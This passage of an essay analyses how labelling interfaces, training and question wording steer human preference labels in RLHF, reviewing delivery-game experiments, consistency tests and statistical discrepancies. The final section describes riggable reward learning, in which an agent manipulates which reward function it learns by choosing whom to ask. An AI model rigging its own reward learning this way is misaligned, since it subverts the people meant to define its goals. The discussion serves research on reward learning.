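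Filtering of this kind shows that a dataset's verdicts depend on which labellers the developer considers reliable, but it can't show that the remaining verdicts are closer to what people value. In PluriHarms, the average rating was 6 for a question about where the head of Goldman Sachs went to college and 51 for a request for personal details about pupils at a named school. A labeller who draws this distinction will have more varied ratings on privacy than one who marks every request about named people as harmful. Strict labellers may therefore look consistent partly because they are strict, and the measure can penalise people for judging cases individually.

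It would help to keep a random half of the labellers and count how many majorities change, since some prompts are so close to the threshold that any smaller group might reverse the majority. It would also help to train reward functions on the filtered and unfiltered labels and compare the results. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report the random comparison, and they describe the effect on reward functions as an open question.

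Their results also suggest that a developer might gain more by rewriting the questions on troublesome themes than by dismissing labellers. Age, politics, education and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. In their statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between people for about a ninth.

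A more direct check is to show labellers some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answers. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. The repeats would detect people who answer at random, but could not distinguish people who have no view from people whose view depends on what comes to mind.

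### Which option comes first

Psychologists have known for decades that presentation order affects judgement, as Ghafouri and colleagues note in their review of older work. Their order test would show people the same two responses in both orders, but they did not apply it to either dataset, so their results don't show how strong the effect is in RLHF.

A small position bias would be enough to distort a reward function. In the coin example from the delivery game, 73 of 100 labellers prefer the segment with the coin, which gives the coin a fitted reward of about 1. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 always choose the segment on the left, and the other 90 split in the same proportion as before.

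| Position of the segment with the coin | Labellers in 100 who choose it | Fitted reward for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 76 | 1.1 |
| Always on the right | 66 | 0.65 |
| Random | 71 | 0.9 |

Randomising the position prevents the bias from favouring one kind of segment. This matters most when position would otherwise correlate with something important, as when a developer always puts the new model's response on the left. But randomising doesn't restore the original reward, because the biased labels now look like random errors and the algorithm infers from the extra disagreement that the coin matters less. If position bias is stronger for some pairs than for others, such as pairs of long responses that people don't finish reading, the rewards will shrink by different amounts.

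The order of pairs across a session also matters. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a review of interfaces for collecting opinions, points out that earlier items can anchor judgements of later ones, and that people's goals can change as they see what is possible. To address this, different labellers would have to see the pairs in different sequences, because randomising left and right only changes the order within each pair.

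### Scores, choices and rankings

People can give conflicting answers depending on whether they score options separately or choose between them. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1971 finding in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected one a higher rating. If developers turned such scores into a comparison, the label would be the opposite of the one the labeller would have given if asked to choose.

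Neither ratings nor comparisons are clearly the correct format. Ratings require people to use the scale consistently throughout, and Ou and colleagues cite evidence that people are poor at such absolute judgements. Comparisons avoid the scale, but each one provides less information, and they can be circular, as when a labeller prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The usual preference models can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because each option gets a single score and no three scores can satisfy all three preferences. If a labeller always answers this way, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts a 50 per cent chance of either choice in each comparison. The algorithm would then treat the labeller as having no preference among the options.

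Ou and colleagues compared six interfaces in an experiment with 360 people, written up in 2022 and published in 2026. A program proposed colour adjustments to a photograph or summaries of a text, and used people's feedback to improve its next proposals. Some people rated one proposal at a time, some chose between two, and others rated or ranked several at once. In one version, people could also show how far apart the ranked options were.

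The researchers recommend ranking several options and recording the distances between them, because this combines the strengths of ratings and comparisons. They wanted to find a useful interface for improving proposals, not the format that best records what people already prefer. Showing more options may also create a new problem, since the older research Ghafouri and colleagues review includes evidence that adding an irrelevant alternative can change which of the original options people choose.

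### Whether labellers can decline to choose

Surveys get very different results when they offer a "don't know" option, according to the same review. Without that option, people with no opinion tend to give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A labelling screen that offers only two responses likewise gives people no way to say they have no preference.

The fitted reward depends on both the available buttons and what the developer does with the answers. Suppose that 40 of 100 labellers have no view about the two segments in the coin example, and that 73 per cent of the other 60 prefer the one with the coin. If everyone has to choose and the 40 pick at random, about 64 people will choose the segment with the coin, and the coin's fitted reward will be 0.57. If the 40 can press "can't tell" and the developer discards those answers, the coin's fitted reward will be 1.

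An "equally good" button has a different effect if a tie counts as half a vote for each segment, as it did for Christiano and colleagues. If the 40 labellers declared a tie, the reward would be 0.57, the same as if they had guessed. The coin's estimated reward is therefore either 0.57 or 1, depending on which of two similar buttons people press when they are unsure.

Whether to discard uncertain answers depends on why the labellers were uncertain. If the 40 labellers didn't notice the coin, discarding their answers does no harm, because those answers contain no information about its value. But if they noticed it and thought the segments were about equally good, that is evidence that the coin matters little to them, and discarding their answers would make it seem more important than it is. A developer could distinguish these cases by asking people why they declined to choose.

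Ou and colleagues included an "I don't know" option in all six of their interfaces. That makes the interfaces fairer to compare, but it means the experiment can't show how the option affected people's answers.

### Suggested and swapped answers

Some labelling tools save time by filling in an answer for a person to check. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined how people correct AI-suggested labels. The task had objective answers, so the researchers could count missed errors. They found a weak tendency for people to report fewer errors when doing so saved them work. The main findings held after excluding everyone who gave the same answer on all 10 items, so a few careless people can't explain them.

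Among participants who answered questions about their attitudes to AI, those with a more favourable view left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and the less favourable half were more accurate overall. More than half of all participants did not answer these questions, and they performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain the results.

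Comparisons between two responses usually have no objective answer, so a developer can't count how often labellers wrongly accept a suggestion. If the suggestion comes from the model being trained, accepting it without thinking is as circular as following a displayed reward estimate.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how well people notice when a label does not match the choice they made. It adapted a psychology method called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected. Fifty people recruited online read a context and two AI responses and chose the better one. The researchers swapped 200 of these choices, about four per person.

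Many people did not object to the swaps. Even those who described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards had failed to report most of their own swapped trials during the task, and nine of them had reported none. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, as earlier work that measured people's pupils suggests they sometimes do. Either way, the wrong label is stored in the training dataset.

Some participants who couldn't identify the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. This suggests they had kept some of their original preference, so the results do not show that people had no preference to begin with. The experiment is better evidence about how to check labels. Asking labellers to confirm their answers may catch few mistakes, while asking for a written explanation could reveal that the recorded label is wrong. The experiment also suggests that people might accept a suggested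 preference as easily as a suggested fact, although it presented the swapped response as the person's own choice, not as a machine's advice.

### Knowing that a machine will learn from the answers

Labellers usually know that their answers will train an AI system. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether this knowledge affects people's choices in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

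In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 from an AI or another participant. The researchers told roughly half of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the others nothing about training. Everyone received a bonus of 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly selected round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

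People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did (p = 0.01), and accepted higher offers about as often. They may have wanted to face a more generous AI later, so the second experiment added a group who would train an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and about as many as the people who expected to face the AI themselves.

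Treiman and colleagues show the acceptance rates only in graphs, but their test statistics imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and between 0.6 and 0.7 in the second. Some of this difference may be due to feeling watched, which may make people behave more fairly, rather than to the idea of training an AI. In every round, the people training an AI saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the system would use their response, while the control group saw neither.

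The change can persist after its cause is removed. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports that people who had trained an AI continued to respond differently when they returned to play again, even though they had been told that their answers would no longer train one. The researchers interpret this as a habit. If it also happens in commercial labelling, experience on one project could affect a person's answers on the next, and a developer could not restore their usual behaviour simply by changing the instructions.

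It's less clear why people change their behavior. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. The experiment may have brought out participants' existing tendency to reject unfair offers, without their thinking about what the AI would learn.

Later experiments support that explanation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that they were training an AI that would respond to offers from them or others in a later session. In this setup, accepting low offers would both earn participants money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they were following intuition rather than calculating what would pay best.

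Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to learn. A system meant to predict how people spend their own money will predict wrongly if they become stricter when they know it is learning from their choices. A chatbot developer may instead want to know how people think an AI should behave, and telling them the purpose of the task could then improve the labels. The shift also doesn't always occur. When Balagopalan and colleagues told people that their descriptions of meals or dogs would help to enforce a rule, the descriptions did not change significantly.

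### Unintended effects beside deliberate ones

Some of these accidental effects seem about as large as those that researchers have produced on purpose. People who saw Dandekar and colleagues' crash video labelled more cautiously than those who saw the good driving, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In the ultimatum game, people training an AI saw a reminder about the use of the data, with a picture of a webcam. The effect of training an AI was about 0.2 on the same scale in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, assuming that acceptance rates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The comparison is only rough because the tasks have little in common.

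Another example comes from the delivery game, where the control groups in the display and training experiments differed by 13 percentage points in how well their labels fitted regret. That gap is larger than the roughly 7 points added by training people in regret. The two experiments differed in several ways, and their use of different pairs may explain much of the gap.

A control group shows what people do with one interface, not what they would do without any influence. If the control interface already encourages people to look ahead, steering them toward judging by regret will seem to have little effect, while the same steering might seem effective against a different control. A researcher could check this by testing a reworded question in several ordinary interfaces, for example with and without a "can't tell" button. An improvement that appears in all of them is more likely to be due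 to the rewording.

There is even less reason to treat the usual procedure as neutral in commercial labelling. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) compares RLHF to both a survey and content moderation. Developers tell labellers in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. A developer who adds a displayed score or a new question is changing a process that already guides labellers' answers.

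Some influences on labels are more acceptable than others, and some are easier to remove. A reward function should not depend on which response was on the left, and developers can measure that effect by reversing the order. It is harder to decide whether labellers should score responses or choose between them, because there may be no independent record of their preferences to check their answers against.

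Developers also cannot judge whether steering has worked by checking that labels are consistent. A labeller who always picks the segment with the higher displayed score will give the same answer whatever the wording or order. That labeller would pass the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, even if the score came from a mistaken reward function.

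## Whether steered labels produce a better reward function

Consistency and conformance describe the labels, but a developer collects labels to get a reward function that makes an agent behave well. Better conformance ought to help. When Knox and colleagues simulated labellers on 100 delivery maps in 2022, each preference model led to the best driving when the same model had generated the labels. Driving was worst when the algorithm assumed regret but the labels followed partial return.

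Unlike simulated labellers, people don't conform perfectly to a preference model, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether labels from their steered groups led to better driving than labels from their control groups.

### How the study scored a reward function

The researchers fitted a reward function to each group's labels, assuming the labels followed the target preference model. They gave the algorithm the features of the game that might carry a reward, such as coins and roadblocks, so it only had to estimate the reward for each. They then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards and calculated its average score under the true rewards across all starting cells.

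Points mean little without a comparison, so they rescaled the result:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $V$ is the learned policy's average score, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average score of a van moving at random, and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the average score of the best possible driving. If random driving averages -30 points, the best driving 40 and the learned policy 36, the normalised return is 66/70, or 0.94. The researchers call a normalised return above 0.9 near-optimal, which in this example means an average score above 33 points.

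Without discounting, the scale would have no lower limit, because a van could circle forever on plain road and lose a point with every move. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.999, which limits this loss to about 1,000 points.

They also tested how the results depended on the number of labels. As in the 2022 study, they split each group's labels into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part, and recorded the share of parts that led to near-optimal driving. They repeated this with 10 shuffles of the labels. To keep the comparison fair, they randomly discarded labels from the larger groups until every group in an experiment had the same number. That left 1,793 labels per group in the display experiment, 473 in the training experiment and 434 in the question experiment.

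### What happened in the five experiments

The table compares each steered group with its control group. "Yes" in the third column means a statistically significant improvement in loss under the target model. The last column gives the researchers' reading of their graphs, because they ran no significance tests on driving.

| Experiment | Target model | Did labels conform better? | Did driving improve? |
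|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer | Regret | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Tunnel | Change in expected return | No clear change | Yes |
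| Tunnel | Regret | No clear change | Mixed |

Driving improved in eight of the ten comparisons. In the mixed case, the question about decision-making helped when the algorithm had many labels, but made no difference or did harm when it had few.

The results are encouraging for steering, but they fit poorly with the explanation that it works by increasing conformance. Driving improved in five of the six comparisons where conformance rose significantly, and in three of the four where it did not. In the transfer experiment, for example, regret training left noiseless accuracy at about 73 per cent, yet the trained group's labels led to near-optimal driving more often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count this as evidence that training in one game can improve the reward function learned in another. They may be right, but the improvement apparently did not come from closer conformance to regret,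 at least as they measured it.

The reward function could improve without better conformance for several reasons. The algorithm may learn much more from some pairs than from others, so a group could make the same number of errors but on pairs that affect the reward function less. Steering might also make people more careful. The driving results have no significance tests, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

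Another problem with the display experiment is that the groups saw different pairs, which matters especially for partial return. A segment that ended the game early appeared in 46 per cent of the partial return group's pairs, compared with 21 per cent of the control group's. An algorithm that assumes partial return depends heavily on such pairs, so it might have learned more from the steered group even if the displayed score had no effect. The regret group also saw more of these pairs (41 per cent), but an algorithm that assumes regret does not need them.

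Where steering helped, it may mainly have reduced the number of labels needed. In the display experiment, the algorithm learned near-optimal driving from the largest sets of the control group's labels as often as from the largest sets of the partial return group's. A developer would then have to weigh steering against buying more labels. The researchers paid one trained labeller as much as two untrained ones, but they compared results from equal numbers of labels, not equal budgets.

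### Why training toward partial return failed

Training people to follow partial return raised noiseless accuracy by 22 percentage points, one of the largest effects in the study. But the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their labels than from the control group's.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the problem to a constant in the reward at each step, which the algorithm can't recover from partial-return preferences between segments of equal length. Without that constant, it can't determine whether driving around loses or earns points.

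Segments that end early can show whether the learned reward is off by a constant amount per move. Suppose one van reaches the destination on its first move, while another crosses two plain cells and reaches it on its third. Their true partial returns are 50 and 48, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the quicker van with probability 0.88. If the algorithm wrongly adds 2 to the reward for every move, the totals become 52 and 54, and the predicted probability falls to 0.12. Labels from people who follow partial return would contradict that prediction.

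Knox and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2022 and picked pairs by hand to overcome it. When they removed only the pairs with early endings from their human labels, the partial return model's normalised return was -12.7, far below that of random driving, while the regret model still scored 0.999.

For the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead generated segments from random moves, because they wanted a more realistic procedure. Of the 500 pairs, 72 contained a segment that ended early. But the partial return model needs early endings both at the destination and at a sheep, because they push the constant in opposite directions. If people prefer a van that is still driving to one that has hit a sheep, the algorithm can fit their choice by making every move more rewarding, whereas if they prefer a van that has made its delivery to one that is still driving, it can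 fit their choice by making every move more costly. A van moving at random presumably rarely reaches the single destination, so most of the early endings may have been at a sheep and pushed the constant in the wrong direction.

To test their explanation, the researchers added 50 synthetic pairs to each group's labels. In each pair, one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. The partial return model labeled these pairs using the true rewards. The algorithm that assumed partial return then produced near-optimal driving more often for every group and set size. The results for the algorithm that assumed regret hardly changed, as expected if it never had the problem.

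The test supports the diagnosis, but its design made that result easier to get. The 50 added labels were correct by construction, and all of them favoured making the delivery, which is much of what the algorithm had failed to learn. The missing constant also affected the control group's labels, so it explains why both groups' labels led to poor driving but not why the trained group's results were worse.

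One possible reason is that people in the control group looked ahead, so their labels contained some information about which way the van ought to go, and training toward partial return removed it. This is supported by a surprising result, that the algorithm that assumed partial return learned good reward functions from people trained in regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have learned something like the optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 is possible, but they left this question for future work. Their suggestion is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the fitted function had one number for each feature, whereas the advantage of a move depends on where the van is on the map. With only 10 people in each group, chance could also have contributed.

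The study concludes that "all training-based interventions resulted in learning more aligned reward functions", but its summary table marks partial return training as worse than no training, and its results section reports only partial support. The table and results section agree with each other, so the conclusion's claim is the one to disregard.

A developer who wants partial return labels therefore has to choose the pairs as carefully as the training. Many earlier systems avoided the problem by making every run equally long, so that adding a constant to the reward changes every run's total by the same amount. This doesn't work for tasks where finishing sooner is part of doing well. Using early endings, however, requires assuming that labellers attach no value to what happens after the end. Knox and colleagues point out that this could be wrong if finishing one task frees the agent to start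 another.

### When perfect conformance is not enough

Imperfect labellers do not fully explain the failure. Knox and colleagues also ran simulations in which each algorithm received labels generated by the preference model it assumed, including labels for pairs with early endings. With 3,000 labels per map, the partial return model led to near-optimal driving on 91 of 100 maps and the regret model on 96. With 30 labels per map, the figures were 73 and 83. No amount of steering could do much better than this in such a game, and partial return was still the weaker target.

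The gap became much wider when outcomes were uncertain. On one set of 10 maps, moving into some cells ended the game with an equal chance of winning 1,000 points or losing 50, while a safe cell gave 50. The gamble is worth 475 points on average, so a good agent should take it. After 3,000 perfectly conforming labels, the algorithm that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy on all 10 maps, and the one that assumed partial return found none.

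As with the smaller gamble for a prize of 9 or 11, the labels ranked the outcomes but didn't show whether the gamble was worth taking. Random labelling errors might have revealed this, but the outcomes were too far apart for a labeller to make them. Training people to follow partial return more closely would have made no difference, because the labels already followed it exactly.

### How much weight the results can bear

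The algorithm received labels only from subjects who passed a screening. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, for failing the comprehension test or for preferring a collision with a sheep. They don't know how many they excluded from the display experiment, because they lost the data. That experiment followed the procedure of the 2022 study, in which Knox and colleagues excluded 93 of 143 people.

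Exclusions were also uneven in the training experiment. The control group and the partial return group each lost 9 of 19 people, while the regret group lost 1 of 11. The longer regret lessons may have taught people more about the game, or the regret group may have happened to get better recruits. Either way, the control group kept roughly the better half of its recruits, while the regret group kept nearly all of them. If weaker recruits also label less well, the experiment may have understated the effect of regret training.

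The exclusions also matter in practice. A developer can test whether labellers understood the instructions, but removing everyone who ever prefers a collision requires knowing in advance that collisions are the worst outcome. An ordinary group of labellers would include many of the people these experiments excluded, and nobody knows how those people respond to steering.

The number of labels also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten people gave 50 labels each, and one person's labels tend to resemble one another because people have habits. If each person gives $m$ labels and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, then $n$ labels carry about as much information as

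$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 labels each and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 labels are worth 500/5.9, or about 85.

The real correlation is unknown, but 0.1 is not an extreme assumption, and it changes which effects on labels look secure. The gains from partial return training, 22 points in the delivery game and 26 in the space game, would still be very unlikely to arise by chance. The gains of about 7 points from regret training and about 10 points from asking about immediate outcomes could easily be chance. This rough calculation treats the groups as having labelled unrelated pairs. They labelled the same pairs, so a proper analysis would be somewhat more sensitive.

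The driving results share this weakness. The 10 shuffles regroup the same labels from the same people, so they show how much the results depend on which labels the algorithm receives, but not on who gave them. Leaving out one person at a time would show whether a single careful or careless labeller accounts for an improvement. Repeating the experiment with new people would be an even better test.

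Some of the published statistics conflict. For partial return training in the transfer experiment, the summary table marks the rise in noiseless accuracy as significant at p < 0.01, while an appendix gives p = 0.049. According to the table, its figure comes from a Wilcoxon test, which compares matched labels, whereas the appendix reports Fisher's exact test, which compares only the two groups' totals. The different tests could explain the discrepancy, but 0.049 is still hard to explain, because a rise from 60.0 to 86.3 per cent with nearly 500 labels in each group should give a value far below 0.001 on Fisher's test.

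For regret training in the delivery game, the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. The appendix gives p = 0.0025, but the published accuracies and label counts imply a value of about 0.02, even assuming every label is independent.

The number of people in the display experiment is also unclear. The main text reports 39 people in the partial return group, each of whom labelled at most 50 pairs. Together they could have supplied at most 1,950 labels, but the group supplied 2,532. The appendix lists 25 people in a second round of data collection, so either the group was larger than 39 or some people took part twice.

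This makes the asterisks in the summary table a poor guide to which of the smaller effects are real. It doesn't change the direction of any effect, and the largest effects on labels don't depend on the exact significance threshold.

### Did people just learn the rewards better?

The driving results also bear on the objection that steering merely taught people more about the game's rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that this effect may be mixed with the intended one, but they expect it to be small because each group's labels best fitted its own target model.

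This answer is a good one for partial return, since training people in partial return made their labels fit regret worse. It is less convincing for regret, because people trained in regret failed the comprehension test less often than anyone else and their labels led to good reward functions under both preference models, as better understanding would predict. The answer also relies on the display, training and question experiments. In the transfer experiment, the control group's labels fitted regret better than the labels of people trained in regret.

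Which explanation is right matters a great deal for deciding what to copy, though it may not matter to a developer who only wants better driving. If the improvement came from understanding the task better, longer practice with it could be enough, and nobody would need to be taught a preference model.

### When nobody knows the true reward

All of these results measure driving against rewards that the researchers had taught to participants. Knox and colleagues describe this as a common experimental design, in which researchers teach people a way of scoring behaviour, hide it from the algorithm, and then use it to judge what the algorithm learns. This lets researchers tell whether a reward function is accurate. Outside an experiment, a developer can't calculate the normalised return, because that requires the rewards the labels are supposed to reveal. The developer can still measure how well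 the fitted reward function predicts the labels, but steering can improve those predictions while making the reward function worse.

A hypothetical company trains labellers to compare deliveries by a score based on time and fuel. The labellers also care about how close the van passes to children playing in the street, which the score omits. In 70 of 100 comparisons, the score and the labellers' own judgement favour the same delivery. In the other 30, the labellers would choose the lower-scoring delivery because its van stays farther from the children.

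| | Labels that match the taught score | Labels that match people's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 100% |
| After fully successful training | 100% | 70% |

The fitted reward function gives no weight to the children, so a van trained on the new labels will ignore them wherever it drives, including in situations that no labeller saw. The training has still worked by every measure in the delivery experiments, since conformance has risen by 30 points and the van would do very well on the taught score.

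The training has also removed the evidence of the mistake. Before the training, 30 of every 100 labels contradicted the score, and a developer who examined those pairs would have found children in all of them. But a developer who treats every departure from the target model as error has no reason to examine them.

The damage in this example comes from teaching people a particular score. Someone who learned only the rule behind partial return, and added up how good or bad each moment seemed by their own standards, would also count the children. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have this kind of steering in mind, but even the transfer experiment did not show whether people can apply the rule without a list of rewards.

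A developer could get some independent evidence by training one agent on steered labels and another on ordinary ones, then asking people who have not been steered to compare the two agents' complete runs. If outcomes are certain and both runs start in the same place and continue to the end, partial return and regret always rank them the same way, so the result would not depend on which of the two models the judges follow. Complete runs take longer to watch than three-move segments, and judges can only object to what they see, but in the example they would have a good chance of noticing a van that drives too close to children.

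## Whether steering changes people's answers or their values

Labellers taught to rank deliveries by time and fuel might still care about the children in the street as much as before, or they might come to think, after a few hundred comparisons, that time and fuel are what matter. Their labels would look the same in both cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their kind of steering changes only how people use their reward function to produce a preference, not the function itself. They have some evidence for this, but most of it depends on the researchers having chosen the reward function themselves.

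### Why the rewards stayed fixed in the delivery game

In one experiment, all the groups learned the same rewards before labelling. Participants took the comprehension test after labelling, so it also gives a rough check on whether steering had disturbed what they knew. The questions covered the goal of the game (maximising profit), what happens when the van hits a sheep, and whether driving over brick is ever a good choice. Participants whose data the researchers kept still answered more than half of the questions correctly.

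The test measured what people remembered about the rewards, and nobody asked how much they cared about them. They had little reason to care, because the researchers paid a flat fee for completing the study, whether or not the van reached its destination. The rules of the game set the value of a coin, so steering could not change it.

The groups trained to follow a preference model had even less opportunity to express values. At the end of their training, the partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?" People can answer that correctly by adding up three numbers, without preferring any path. It is therefore very plausible that the training didn't change their values. It is also odd to call their answers preferences, although the algorithm stores them in the same form as any other label.

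In the delivery game, the researchers set the values, so they could treat it as unlikely that people would start judging by different ones. That reasoning does not carry over to a task where people bring their own values. A labeller asked which chatbot reply has "better immediate outcomes" might decide that the developer wants replies that comfort people, and begin to judge by comfort.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty. They write, in reviewing earlier work, that judgements in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable underlying preferences. This is compatible with their main claim if preferences change with the interface but the reward function underlying them is more stable.

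### People followed a rule they only partly accepted

After the labelling, the researchers reminded each trained group of the rule it had learned and asked, "How often did you agree with this?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The table shows the average answers alongside the noiseless accuracy of the target model.

| Experiment | Rule taught | Average agreement | Accuracy, control group | Accuracy, trained group |
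|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Partial return | 4.2 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 6.3 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Transfer | Partial return | 4.8 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Transfer | Regret | 6.6 | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Labels changed most among the people who agreed least with the rule they were taught. In the transfer experiment, the partial return group followed its rule 86 per cent of the time but rated its agreement with the rule at a lukewarm 4.8. The regret group rated its agreement at 6.6 but labelled much as untrained people did. If training worked by persuading people, we would expect the group that agreed more with its rule to change its labels more.

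The ratings also follow the same order as the control groups' labels, which fitted regret better than partial return. An average of 4.2 is about what one would expect from people who still thought it mattered where the van was heading, since they would agree with partial return in the many pairs where both rules pick the same path. The partial return group also rated the researchers' explanations 5.8 out of 7 for how much they helped with decisions, but people can find instructions useful without believing them.

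Chance probably doesn't explain these results, even though each group had only ten people. The difference in the transfer experiment was statistically significant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no test for the training experiment, but the variances they give imply that the 2.1-point gap is more than three times its standard error. Politeness can't easily explain the gap either, because the researchers had just told each group that its rule was the right one.

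It is harder to tell whether training changed anyone's opinion of the rule, because the researchers asked only once, at the end. Regret training may have raised agreement to 6.3, and partial return training to 4.2. The question was also about the rule for comparing paths, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what people valued in the game.

Still, the ratings fit the view that steering changed people's answers without changing their values. They also show that the labels don't reveal whether labellers agree with the rule, since one who accepts it and one who rejects it can give the same answer.

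Whether this matters depends on why the labeller disagreed. The disagreement does no harm if the labeller objected that the van is driving away from the destination and the algorithm does the planning itself. But if the objection was that the score leaves out the children, planning can't fix the problem. A labeller could give a rating of 4 for either reason. To tell them apart, a developer could take a sample of pairs where labellers dislike the prescribed answer and ask them what it overlooks.

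### When there may be no settled value to protect

So far, the argument has assumed that people have values before anyone asks about them. Many psychologists doubt this, at least for unfamiliar questions. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise the work of Paul Slovic, who wrote on the construction of preference in 1995, people don't carry a complete ranking of options in their heads but construct their preferences as they answer. A treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate attracts different choices from one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are the same treatment. Baruch Fischhoff put the doubt bluntly in the title of a 1991 paper, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*

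If people have no underlying preferences, the claim that steering leaves their reward function unchanged is empty. But research on political opinion, also reviewed by Ghafouri and colleagues, suggests a less extreme possibility, that people hold many considerations, often conflicting, and answer from the ones that come to mind. Suppose a labeller comparing two chatbot replies has six considerations that favour the accurate reply and four that favour the kind one, and answers from whichever occurs to her first. If all ten are equally likely to come first, she will pick the accurate reply 60 per cent of the time. If a new question makes each of the four twice as likely to come first as each of the six, her chance of picking the accurate reply falls to 6 in 14, or 43 per cent.

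An algorithm that uses the standard choice rule would score the accurate reply 0.41 higher than the kind one before the question changed and 0.29 lower afterwards. Yet the labeller still has the same ten considerations. If those are her values, steering has changed only her answer. If her values also include how much weight she gives each consideration, those weights may not exist independently of how she is asked, in which case the new question has helped form the value it was supposed to measure.

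The delivery game avoids this problem almost entirely because the researchers supplied exact values. Judgements about whether a reply is politically neutral or a joke is cruel are highly exposed to it, and developers routinely collect such labels.

One reply is that some ways of constructing a preference are better than others. Payne, Bettman and Schkade wrote in 1999 of a building code for preferences, which would rule out badly constructed preferences without telling people what to prefer. One standard might be passing the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. They also mention that a genuine preference predicts what people do when they have a real choice. A preference can meet these standards even if the person formed it during the labelling session.

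By these standards, steering might even improve on an ordinary labelling screen. A question that reminds people to consider where a conversation is heading gives them more to think about, and they may be glad of the reminder. Partial return training instead told people to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later, which most of them apparently thought relevant. Leaving this out may suit the algorithm, but it makes the judgements a poor guide to what people really value.

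The agreement question was a weak test of whether people endorse a rule on reflection, because each group had heard the case for only one rule. A better test would find pairs where a person's earlier choice broke the rule, present the best argument on each side, and let the person decide whether to change the choice or give up the rule. People who change the choice are treating it as a mistake. If they keep it after hearing both arguments, the label should record their reason for objecting to the rule. Neither answer would prove that a settled value existed beforehand, but an interface whose rule survives this test is closer to helping people think than to dictating their answers.

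### Learning that the learner can rig

Computer scientists have tried to define what it means for a learning process to discover a goal without helping to create it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize its reward. In the paper's running example, a child asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final.

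| What the parents will say | What the choice of parent does | Name for the process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, though the child doesn't know what | Nothing, since either parent gives the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor, with even odds for each parent separately | It can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Banker from the mother, doctor from the father | It decides the career | Riggable |

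In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can do no more than reveal those facts. Write $h$ for everything the agent has done and observed, $\mu$ for a way the world might be, and $R$ for a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ makes this equation true for every $h$ and $R$:

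$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The history affects the reward function only through the agent's beliefs about the world. An unriggable process meets a weaker condition, that the reward function the agent expects to learn, on average, is the same whatever the agent does.

A riggable learning process gives the agent a reason to manipulate which reward function it learns. Suppose the banker's reward function gives 10 points and the doctor's gives 1, and asking the mother loses a point under both. An agent that knows the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor asks the mother, because 9 is better than 1, even though asking her is the worse action under either reward function. In one of the simulations, both parents would have said doctor, and the agent learned not to ask. It stayed undecided between the careers and went for the money, which was worth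 4.9 by its own estimate but -0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

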